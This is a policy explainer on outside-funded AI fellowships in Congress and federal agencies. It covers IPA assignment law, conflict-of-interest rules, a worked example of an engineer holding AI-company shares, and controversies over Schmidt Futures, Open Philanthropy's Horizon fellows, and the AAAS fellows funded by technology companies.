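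A senior person on assignment who answers to a Senate-confirmed official is probably an inferior officer at most, and a department head can appoint inferior officers. But some assignments are approved by the department head's subordinates. At the Geological Survey, part of the Interior Department, office chiefs can approve them. If an office chief brought in someone who turned out to be an officer, the appointment would probably be invalid, and a company harmed by that person's decision could challenge it in court.

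The Supreme Court ruled on the Appointments Clause again in June 2025, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*. It upheld the appointment of a panel of outside health experts because the health secretary appoints them, can remove them and can review their decisions. The ruling should reassure agencies whose senior assignees have similar supervision and the department head's approval, but it doesn't help agencies where an office chief gave the assignees their posts.

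### Conflicts of interest in agencies

Section 208 of the criminal code bars employees, including people on IPA assignments, from working on a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. The rule also covers the financial interests of any organization that employs them, including the nonprofit that employs a fellow on a detail.

Agencies have mishandled conflicts of interest before. From 2011 to 2014, the deputy director of an industry nonprofit also ran the public housing policymaking division at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Her division wrote rules for the organizations her nonprofit represented, and the department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest". In the 1990s, a manager on assignment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million of Defense Department procurement, including about $11 million to Livermore.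 The office asked for a waiver only after the manager had started work.

An exemption lets people on leave from a university help write general rules that affect the university. It doesn't cover people on leave from nonprofits.

Section 208 covers only financial interests. If a fellow's nonprofit is applying for a grant from the agency, the fellow can't help decide who gets it. But the fellow can work on AI regulation even if the nonprofit's main donor wants stricter rules, provided neither the fellow nor the nonprofit stands to gain financially. Sections 203 and 205 also bar fellows from representing outsiders before the government, so a fellow couldn't press the nonprofit's case with another agency. Most concern about donors' influence is about their opinions and priorities, which these laws mostly don't address.

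In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was unconstitutional because it bypassed Congress's annual spending process. Cui and colleagues warned that the same reasoning could threaten IPA assignments funded by outside bodies. The Supreme Court rejected that ruling in May 2024.

### Who can see the arrangements

Outsiders can find out little about who is working in agencies under the act. Whether someone has to file a public financial report depends on the post, and people on details with ad hoc duties generally don't have to. Agencies used to send OPM a copy of every agreement, but OPM dropped that requirement in 1996. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended in 2022 that OPM collect better data, OPM objected that this would be a burden and discourage agencies from using the program.

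Cui and colleagues had to build a sample of 175 people from news articles and public records requests. They couldn't say how many people were on IPA assignments across the government, or how many of them were funded by donors.

### The separate rules for Congress

The 1970 act applies to a "Federal agency", which the U.S. Code defines to include executive agencies, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition doesn't include the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. OPM can add "similar agencies", but a senator's office has little in common with the congressional bodies already listed. The press accounts are therefore wrong about fellows in members' offices and on committees, though the act could cover an AI expert at the Library of Congress.

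In the Senate, the basis for outside-paid fellowships is Rule 41 (*United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*). An office can use someone's full-time services for more than 90 days in a year only if the person works for the Senate, works for another part of the government, or agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Outside-paid fellows use the third option, and the code then applies to them as if the Senate paid their salaries. According to a list of forms on the Senate's website in 2016, they also had to take ethics training within 60 days.

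The fellow's supervisor has to tell the Senate Ethics Committee who is paying the fellow and how much at the start of the fellowship, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves. This is more systematic than anything agencies do for people on IPA assignments. But supervisors only have to name the source of the fellow's pay, so they could name TechCongress or Horizon without naming those organizations' donors.

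The Senate also has a rule about funders that goes further than Section 208. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* says that fellows may not work on "issues related to the interest" of whoever pays them, and that this may keep a fellow out of some offices altogether. A fellow paid by a chipmaker, for example, would have to stay away from export controls on chips. The rule is much harder to apply when the funder is a nonprofit whose purpose is to improve AI policy. On a broad reading, that nonprofit's fellows couldn't work on AI at all. Senate offices clearly don't read it that way, since they take fellows specifically to work on AI. The published guidance doesn't settle how much narrower the rule is, or whether a donor's interests count as well as the nonprofit's.

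Several other Senate rules depend on pay. The thresholds below are for 2026:

| Annual pay | What changes for the fellow |
|---|---|
| Over $25,000, on a committee | Must sell substantial holdings that the committee's work could directly affect, unless the Ethics Committee gives permission |
| $130,500 or more | Must report job negotiations with private employers within three business days; wider lobbying limits after leaving |
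| $151,661 or more | Can earn no more than $33,855 a year from outside work |

All full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days face a one-year ban on lobbying the senator they worked for. At $130,500, the second threshold, the ban covers the whole Senate. Horizon's $130,000 salary is $500 below that threshold, unless the Senate also counts the money Horizon gives toward benefits. Horizon's senior fellows are above both higher thresholds.

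The House has its own ethics guidance, which also allows outside sponsors to pay fellows. Under that guidance, a fellow's duties shouldn't benefit the sponsor except by adding to the fellow's knowledge.

### An engineer with shares in an AI company

Suppose an engineer has left a large AI developer but still owns $200,000 of its shares. A nonprofit will pay her $130,000 for a year in Washington, and she has offers of an IPA assignment at the Commerce Department and a placement in a senator's personal office.

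**At Commerce**, Section 208 is her main problem. She can't take part in decisions about testing her old company's models or giving the company a contract. She can usually work on policy for the whole economy, but the ban also covers matters focused on a small, identifiable group. It would probably cover a rule for the five or six companies that train the most powerful models.

The law doesn't force her to sell. She could stay out of those matters or ask for a waiver, which she should get before she starts. Some small holdings in publicly traded companies are exempt, but $200,000 is probably too much to qualify. If her job is to test the most advanced models, staying out would leave her with little to do, so selling is probably the only practical choice. She may have to file a financial report, depending on the post. Even if she doesn't, she would be wise to tell the department's ethics office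 about the shares before she accepts.

**In the senator's office**, she could probably keep the shares, because the rule that makes people sell covers committee staff, not staff in personal offices. She can't knowingly help advance a bill if one of its main purposes is to benefit her, or a small group that includes her, financially. This would rule out work on a tax break written for her old company, but probably not on a broad AI safety bill, even one that could affect the share price.

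She may not have to disclose the shares publicly either. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Financial Disclosure Instructions* (2024) lists fellows among those who may have to file a report, but the duty generally depends on pay. The committee's *Guide for Administrators Quick Reference* (2021) put the threshold at $132,552 for federal employees on loan to Senate committees. The same formula gives $151,661 for 2026, which is more than her $130,000. She should still tell her supervisor, because the Senate also prohibits outside activities that merely look like a conflict of interest, and insider-trading law applies to anything she learns at work.

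If she moved to the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's work on technology, she would probably have to sell, even though she could be doing almost the same work on the same bill as in the senator's office.

The nonprofit's rules can be stricter than the Senate's. To sign TechCongress's conflict-of-interest statement, for example, she might have to deal with the shares before she started work in either office.

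## The case for: fellowships supply expertise government cannot hire

Supporters of these fellowships accept the legal complications of outside pay because they think government can't get AI experts quickly any other way. They argue that congressional offices and agencies have to make decisions about AI even though few people there understand it, that ordinary hiring is slow, and that government jobs pay much less than industry. An office without an independent expert on staff, they say, will get its explanation from a company with money at stake. There is plenty of evidence that government lacks AI experts, but less that it cannot hire them.

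### The shortage in Congress

Congressional aides keep telling Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, "my boss wants to do something on AI". They often have no other instructions, he said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026). In June 2026 two House members released a draft law of nearly 270 pages on the most powerful AI models. Other members then needed someone to read it and tell them whether it made sense.

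That person usually has several other subjects to cover. In October 2026, no House member seemed to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI, according to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is staffing up...?* (Irwin, 2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first, as an "AI fellow". He said every other office has a designated person for AI, but "it's one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". Irwin counted only aides whom members recruit and employ directly. In some offices, a fellow paid by an outside organization may already be the only person working on AI full-time.

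Personal offices get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff. Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills, so he has less access to their staff than some colleagues do. The committees are also short of people. House committees had 1,170 staff in 2023, down from 2,233 in 1992, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Newt Gingrich, the new Republican Speaker, cut about a third of the staff in 1995 to keep a campaign promise. These totals are evidence that committees are overstretched, but they cover staff on every subject, so they don't show how many AI experts the committees have.

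### Hiring and losses in the agencies

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave agencies more than 100 tasks on AI and started a hiring drive. By April 2024, agencies had hired about 150 people into AI roles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024). The White House put the number at 250 by October 2024, according to Lawfare. Agencies had projected about 750 hires by September 2025, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). The October 2024 count was about a third of that projection, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs.

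The agencies reported finishing all the work due by April, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, suspected that fellows on outside salaries had done some of it. Cruz saw this as a scandal, but if he was right, the fellows were filling the gap as supporters say they do. He also agreed that there was a gap, saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, quotes that remark in its case for funding Horizon.

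Many of the new experts didn't stay long. Most federal employees are easy to dismiss during an initial probation period, and many of the AI hires were still on probation when mass dismissals began in February 2025. That month the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the federal center for testing AI models.

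From January 20 to the end of 2025, 19,519 technology staff left the government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Agencies hired few replacements, so the net loss was 17,228. Only about 450 of those who left were laid off, but many of the others say they quit under threat of a layoff or because the workplace had become toxic. The count includes IT managers and telecommunications staff, so AI specialists may have been a small part of it.

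These losses make the shortage worse, but they don't show that government can't hire experts. Agencies hired 250 experts in a year, before the next administration decided to shrink the workforce. A fellowship can't do much about that decision, and an agency that doesn't want experts can also refuse fellows.

The administration soon wanted technologists again. In December 2025 it launched the US Tech Force to bring in about 1,000 engineers for two years each. The program had 6,000 applications by February 2026, and its first recruit started work in May, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, told Fortune (2026) that technology is an area "where we don't have all the skills we need". The Partnership for Public Service warned in a report that the 2025 layoffs may also have put off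 some of the best candidates, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

Five months is slow, but applicants to Horizon's main fellowship wait about a year. The office's wait is much shorter because it meets the fellows only after Horizon has chosen and trained them. For a legislative director who needs help this year, that's an advantage over advertising a job and sorting through hundreds of résumés.

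Less than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, according to Founders Pledge, which blames slow hiring, confusing procedures and low pay. But pay is a weaker argument for fellowships than this suggests, because the ordinary federal scale already reaches what Horizon pays a mid-career fellow, and both are far below a large AI company's salary and stock.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that the main role of organizations like his is "more cultural". He said engineers and government hiring managers come from such different worlds that people who would suit each other never meet, and that someone had compared Horizon to a dating app. This explains what the fellowship adds more convincingly than an argument about pay, since a higher federal salary wouldn't solve that problem.

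### Who explains AI if no one on staff can

Technology companies are keen to supply expertise. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them, according to Transformer. Six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 people, according to Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026). Some of these lobbyists give useful briefings, and they often know the technology far better than the aides they brief. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has plenty of experts on chips but also earns its revenue from selling chips. An aide who can't separate the engineering from the sales plan in such a briefing has to accept or reject the whole thing.

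Lenhart saw what well-informed staff can do when she was a TechCongress fellow in 2020 with the House antitrust subcommittee, which was then investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Over 16 months the subcommittee received nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. When the four chief executives testified that July, the detailed questions caught them off guard. Lenhart credits the committee's staff with leading this work, so her example is better evidence for the value of expertise in Congress than for fellowships in particular.

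### What host offices say

The most detailed testimony from host offices dates from 2018, when an evaluator working for TechCongress interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staffers who had supervised them, four Democrats and three Republicans. The supervisors were very positive. One said the fellow had made the whole office faster, and several valued having someone in meetings with lobbyists who could tell when a technical claim was wrong. Seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies and six on hearings, but only two on bills. The evaluator wasn't looking for poor performance, and the offices had little reason to criticize help they got for free.

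Evidence from 2026 is mostly about demand. Staff who work on export controls, national security, foreign affairs and the electricity grid came to meet the new TechCongress fellows in January. Representative Moran's new position also suggests that at least one member thinks a full-time AI specialist is worth having.

Hiring a fellow with an office's own money is stronger evidence that the fellow was useful. Five fellows from the 2025 class moved into full-time congressional jobs, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). TechCongress announced that one of them, Connor Sandagata, became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, covering AI and export controls. Congressional offices have tight budgets and few salaried positions, so they wouldn't usually hire someone they had found useless.

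### Why send someone with 15 years of experience

Most of this would apply just as well to a bright 26-year-old with a computer science degree, but the programs give additional reasons for recruiting older people.

One reason to recruit experienced people is speed, which was Horizon's main reason for wanting them in its AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Someone who has worked in an agency knows how to get a memo approved by four offices and may already have a security clearance. This reason doesn't apply to senior fellows in the main program, who take the same training as everyone else.

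Horizon also argues that senior fellows can lead projects and advise top officials. It doesn't explain why officials would listen to them more, but it is probably because they have firsthand experience. Suppose a deputy assistant secretary has to decide whether a department should put a new AI model on its internal network. A recent graduate can mostly summarize what other people have written, but a fellow who has made that decision at a bank, and has had to fix the problems caused by a bad one, can describe what goes wrong in practice.

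The government's Tech Force mainly seeks technologists early in their careers, which leaves room for experienced professionals. Amy Paris, a former product manager at the US Digital Service, told FedScoop that the administration had pushed out "amazingly talented" engineers and data scientists and was now looking for less experienced replacements. The people she describes as pushed out have technical skill and government experience, which is close to what Horizon asked for in its Rapid Response call.

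Experience helps most when the placement matches it. JC Cannon, one of TechCongress's first two fellows, had spent 16 years at Microsoft working on online privacy. He joined the Democratic staff of a House health subcommittee and focused on health care privacy. Other placements are less predictable. Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, she told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). A specialist with 15 years in one field might not use much of that knowledge in such a broad job.

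There is hardly any direct evidence that senior fellows achieve more than mid-career ones. Horizon's senior levels are too new to judge, and the 2018 interviews didn't compare fellows by experience.

### The objections to experience

**Experienced people cost more.** A senior fellow in the Rapid Response program earns almost as much as two mid-career fellows in Horizon's main program. The host office pays nothing in either case, but donors could have given it two people for about the same money. Supporters can reply that the office might otherwise use a contractor. TIME reported that after the 2025 dismissals, agencies might have to rely more on outside companies, which cost more than agency staff.

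In 2023, when most Horizon fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't work for a government salary afterward. But the senior Rapid Response salary is well above ordinary federal pay. Either Horizon has decided that speed matters more in this program, or it doesn't expect many of these fellows to stay in government.

**Experienced professionals have closer ties to industry.** Six scientists who took AI fellowships in the Senate in 2023 had come from universities, federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). The longer people work in industry, the more shares and former colleagues they tend to have there, and the easier it is for them to go back. POGO, a group that monitors government for waste and corruption, warns of conflicts of interest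 when fellows work on matters that concern an employer sponsoring them. A fellow who hopes to return to a former employer has a similar reason to go easy on it, even when that employer isn't a sponsor.

Zwetsloot replied to this in 2023 that people who have worked for a big AI company don't necessarily support it, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. He added that Horizon selects people who want to work in public service. That's a fair answer about fellows' opinions, but he doesn't address their shares in AI companies, which the rules for a senator's personal office often let them keep, or the prospect of a job at one.

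Technical skill isn't always useful in a policy job. One of the fellows interviewed in 2018, who had more policy experience than most, credited his success to being an activist rather than an engineer. He thought an engineer knows far more than an office can use, and that this knowledge is worthless without a sense of what can pass. Another fellow admitted that at first he had probably made more work for his colleagues than he saved them.

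Supervisors thought this phase was short, and several said that fellows learned enough to take on serious responsibilities within a month or two, mainly by watching how the office worked. Nobody seems to have checked whether people with long careers adapt faster or slower. They probably have more experience with difficult meetings, but they may be less willing to draft routine letters for a much younger aide.

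**Fellows leave after a year.** *When Military Fellows Replace Hill Staff* (2026) makes this complaint about officers whom the Defense Department lends to House offices. When the officer leaves, the office lacks the expertise again, and its civilian staff have missed the chance to learn the subject. An office also loses an AI fellow's knowledge, even though AI fellows have no department to take it back to. The loss is greater with a senior fellow, because a project can lose its leader halfway through. Brookings adds that federal employees who dislike a change can wait for temporary technologists to leave.

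Supporters point to the fellows whom offices hire afterward. Travis Moore, TechCongress's founder, told New America that he also sees value in fellows returning to the technology industry, where they can apply what they learned about policy to product design. That may well improve the products, but it doesn't help the office they left. Permanent staff leave too. The majority party chooses most committee staff, so many of the House's few AI experts could lose their jobs in January 2027, when Democrats take control.

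The founders agree with their critics that government needs its own permanent experts. Moore told Roll Call that expertise "needs to live in-house", and Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves". This seems to imply that a government with enough permanent experts wouldn't need the fellowships, though Zwetsloot didn't say so. Even a well-staffed agency might want a few people who had recently built AI systems, since a permanent expert who left industry in 2023 would have missed most of what has happened since.

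## The case against: outside pay gives funders influence

Critics of these fellowships object to who pays the fellows, though most agree that government is short of AI experts. They argue that a donor who covers a salary in the office writing a bill gains access to that office and some say over which problems it takes up first, and that the public may never learn who the donor was. In their view, the donor can have this influence without giving orders, simply by paying for people who already share the donor's worries. Reporters and two Republican senators have looked into these arrangements since 2022, starting with money from a former chief executive of Google.

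### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, has invested in many technology companies, including several that work on AI. In March 2022, Politico revealed that Schmidt Futures, an organization through which he gives money, had covered the pay of at least two people in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They came in through a program of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that placed fellows in agencies, some on IPA assignments. *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a December 2022 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, says the science office's general counsel at the time later filed a whistleblower complaint over possible conflicts of interest.

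In August 2021, an official in the White House science office wrote in an internal email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff joined the office as one of the federation's fellows. After six weeks he became the office's acting chief of staff, and the fellowship ended. Politico obtained the email, and Senator Chuck Grassley (2023), an Iowa Republican, later quoted it in a letter.

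Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), published the same day as Politico's article, denied any undue influence. It said that Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the federation's fund, that a neutral party ran the fund, and that Schmidt Futures had no control over specific appointments. It added that the science office had used pooled donations to fund staff for more than 25 years. The email complicates this defense because it connects Schmidt's money to Aidinoff in particular, but it doesn't show that Schmidt chose him. Officials seem to have picked Aidinoff first and then looked for someone to pay him.

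The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 of the federation's fellows in government, including at the Agriculture Department and the Federal Trade Commission. It also doubted that Schmidt Futures was just one of 20 donors, because an article in a science policy journal credited Schmidt Futures with leading the program's creation. The group compared the fellows' posts with Schmidt's investments. One fellow, for example, worked on AI and immigration policy at the federal immigration service, which appeared to have contracts with Rebellion Defense, a military AI startup backed by Schmidt. An overlap like this is a good reason to check for a conflict of interest, but the group didn't identify a decision that any fellow had made in Schmidt's favor.

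Schmidt Futures operated through a limited liability company, so it couldn't itself lend staff under the IPA, but it could support them by giving to the federation. Unlike a charitable foundation, a limited liability company doesn't have to publish its grants, so outsiders couldn't check how much of the program Schmidt was paying for.

Grassley wrote to the science office's director on January 10, 2023, and gave her two weeks to reply. He asked for the names and duties of everyone there on an IPA assignment, their written agreements, and all the office's communications with the federation and Schmidt's organizations. Nearly all of the letter's information about Schmidt comes from Politico, so the letter adds little new evidence. It is unclear what records he received.

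### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

Many of Schmidt's fellows worked on subjects other than AI, such as clean energy. Politico turned to AI policy in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow paid with Open Philanthropy's money, although Young's office said its fellow mostly worked on biosecurity. A fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who wanted to require companies to get a license before working on advanced AI.

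Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog POGO, called this a conflict of interest. He would bar congressional fellows from working on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and from drafting bills or briefing members when the funder could benefit. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's independent ethics office, mainly wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked people to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only looked independent.

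Stretton's rule, applied strictly, would end Horizon's AI placements in Congress, because the funder has an interest in AI policy and the fellows work on it. It would also stop a cancer charity from paying for an oncologist to work on a health committee. Skaggs's rule would let the placements continue but require public disclosure of who funds them.

Other critics were more worried about which problems the fellows would work on. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, feared that lawmakers would neglect the harms of existing systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, agreed, arguing that Congress has so little time for technology that people feel they "get one shot". If that were true, every hour an aide spent on engineered pandemics would leave one less for biased hiring software. Congress has kept returning to AI in the three years since, so its attention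 wasn't as limited as he feared, though an individual aide's time is still limited.

Raji also suspected that a licensing system would protect the companies already in the lead, including two with links to Open Philanthropy. These links were close:

- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as a grant for safety work and not an investment.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, in 2016.
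- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the organization, its funders or its grantees. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies but not smaller ones, because they build less dangerous systems. Raji would reply that licensing also keeps new rivals out of the most profitable part of the market. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size depends on how Congress writes the rule. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in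 June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners".

The article's best evidence of a push for licensing involved a think tank researcher rather than a fellow. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring. RAND said the document was secret only because it wasn't finished, and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis. The episode is evidence about the wider network of groups that Open Philanthropy funds, but not about what a Horizon fellow did in a senator's office.

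Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks nor directed fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when the program was still part of Open Philanthropy.

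Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million, because the number was still changing. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. That figure would have helped show whether Horizon was as independent as he said.

### Company money for fellows in the Senate

Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described an industry-funded fellowship, meaning one that gets some or all of its money from companies with a commercial interest in the policy. The scientific society AAAS had placed six AI fellows in the Senate that October. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had contributed about 35% of the program's money.

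The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023 he told the head of AAAS that its next regular class wouldn't start until September 2024, too late for the AI bills Congress was already discussing. AAAS agreed to a special group within weeks. Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, and some had their companies donate. He gave a small amount himself. Foundations, nonprofits and other individuals paid the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds".

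The six fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and to the offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Heinrich and Rounds already had Horizon fellows, so each of those two offices had at least two people paid with outside money.

Stretton said that most people would object if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison is a good one, and it fits this program better than Horizon because the companies that funded it build AI systems or sell the chips that run them. They stood to gain or lose directly from the rules that the fellows' offices were considering. AAAS replied that no company could influence who became a fellow or where they went, and Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI said they had no part in either. Mundie said the effort was entirely his own initiative and that he hadn't discussed it with the companies he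 worked with. He defended their donations by saying that good policy requires talking to "the people who actually are doing the stuff".

An adviser to two AI companies persuaded AAAS to put AI specialists in the Senate while senators were deciding what to regulate. AAAS rarely ran fellowships on a single issue, and it probably would not have created this one so quickly without him. It is much less clear that the fellowship helped the companies. They provided less than half of the money, and a fellow who knows how the models work could just as easily help a senator see through a company's claims. The Senate's conflict-of-interest guidance doesn't settle the question, because the companies paid AAAS and AAAS paid the fellows.

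The host offices defended their independence. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would "always stand up to industry and special interests". An aide to Wyden said that the senator sets his office's technology policy, but would rather have the money to hire experts himself.

Some company support was more visible. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had technology fellows "presented by" Google and Facebook in the offices of two House Democrats, Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, thought this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. The companies said they hadn't chosen the fellows or the offices. Putting the sponsor's name on a fellowship looks worse than AAAS's arrangement, but it lets everyone in the office know who is paying.

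TechCongress has tried to avoid funder influence. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, provided its first money, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate donations and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, also said he considers it a "red flag" when applicants want to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. This preference for broader interests gives single-issue donors less reason to fund TechCongress fellows, but it also makes the program less useful to an office that wants a full-time AI specialist.

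### Senator Cruz's letters to four agencies

On July 1, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation about their AI staff. He wanted to know who had done the work required by President Biden's executive order on AI. In his letter to the science foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he asked for a list of everyone on an IPA assignment or in a similar program, with their duties and agreements. He also asked how many people the foundation had hired for AI work since October 2023, and set a deadline of July 15 for its response.

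Cruz's evidence was mostly Politico's articles on Schmidt and Horizon and a March 2024 New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Cruz concluded from these reports that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside. That goes further than his sources, because Schmidt and Moskovitz are rich individuals with investments in AI, and no company could have lent staff under the act. A footnote names two officials who had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but their past employment doesn't show that the companies were still paying them.

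The letter also says the science foundation wanted money to help support 1,630 people on IPA assignments, a number that looks wrong. Cui and colleagues found that such people filled about an eighth of the foundation's full-time posts in 2022, so 1,630 of them would imply a staff of more than 13,000, many times its actual size.

Cruz's complaint about secrecy was stronger. Agencies didn't have to report IPA assignments centrally, so even a senator on the responsible committee had to write to each agency to ask who was working there. He also quoted an April 2024 White House task force report recommending that outside institutions spend more on such exchanges. The administration clearly saw outside pay as a good way to get experts and was open about it.

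It is unclear whether any agencies answered. The science foundation hadn't replied to an earlier inquiry from the committee's staff. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* suggested that the letters could begin a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November. They won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, but the administration he was asking about left office that same month.

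### The Washington Examiner on Horizon and Ben Buchanan

The conservative press returned to Horizon in November 2025, when the Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The new evidence was mainly about export controls on advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, two former fellows had worked on these controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Both received offers to stay in government. The newspaper also noted that a senator with a Horizon fellow had introduced a bill on chip exports, but his office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it.

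Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and that some are skeptical of effective altruism. Some fellows had also published essays against apocalyptic views of AI and heavy regulation. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests the program doesn't serve only one party. Support for export controls is also weak evidence of effective altruist influence because, as the article acknowledged, national security hawks want them too. A fellow at the bureau that runs export controls would have worked on them regardless of who was paying.

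The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) describes a different kind of arrangement, using records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The records concern Ben Buchanan, a professor who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Jason Matheny, the center's founding director, joined the White House in March 2021 and brought Buchanan in on an IPA assignment. Buchanan later became one of the main authors of the Biden administration's limits on chip exports.

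Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all the center's money, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. The article connected these facts and reported that some people saw a conflict of interest.

But the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits, so taxpayers paid for his White House work, whereas donors pay for Horizon's fellows. The link to Anthropic is also weak, because the company was only a few months old when Buchanan arrived and its letter about the chip controls came about four years later. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts.

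The newspaper conceded that a connection to the center doesn't mean donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan's case is evidence of influence through that kind of support. Open Philanthropy's money had helped build the place where he did his research, and a former colleague from there then hired him. This would still happen if Congress banned all outside salaries.

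### The wider fight over effective altruism

By then the fellowships had become a small part of a larger political fight. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to write rules that favor it over competitors. The next month Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said effective altruist billionaires were funding (Fortune, 2025).

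In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, extended this argument to the fellowships. Its paper *The $43 Billion Machine* says that programs funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) have "embedded EA-aligned personnel" in Senate offices and several departments, and calls for scrutiny of them. The $43 billion is mostly money that donors have pledged to all their causes but not yet spent, and very little of it has gone to fellowships.

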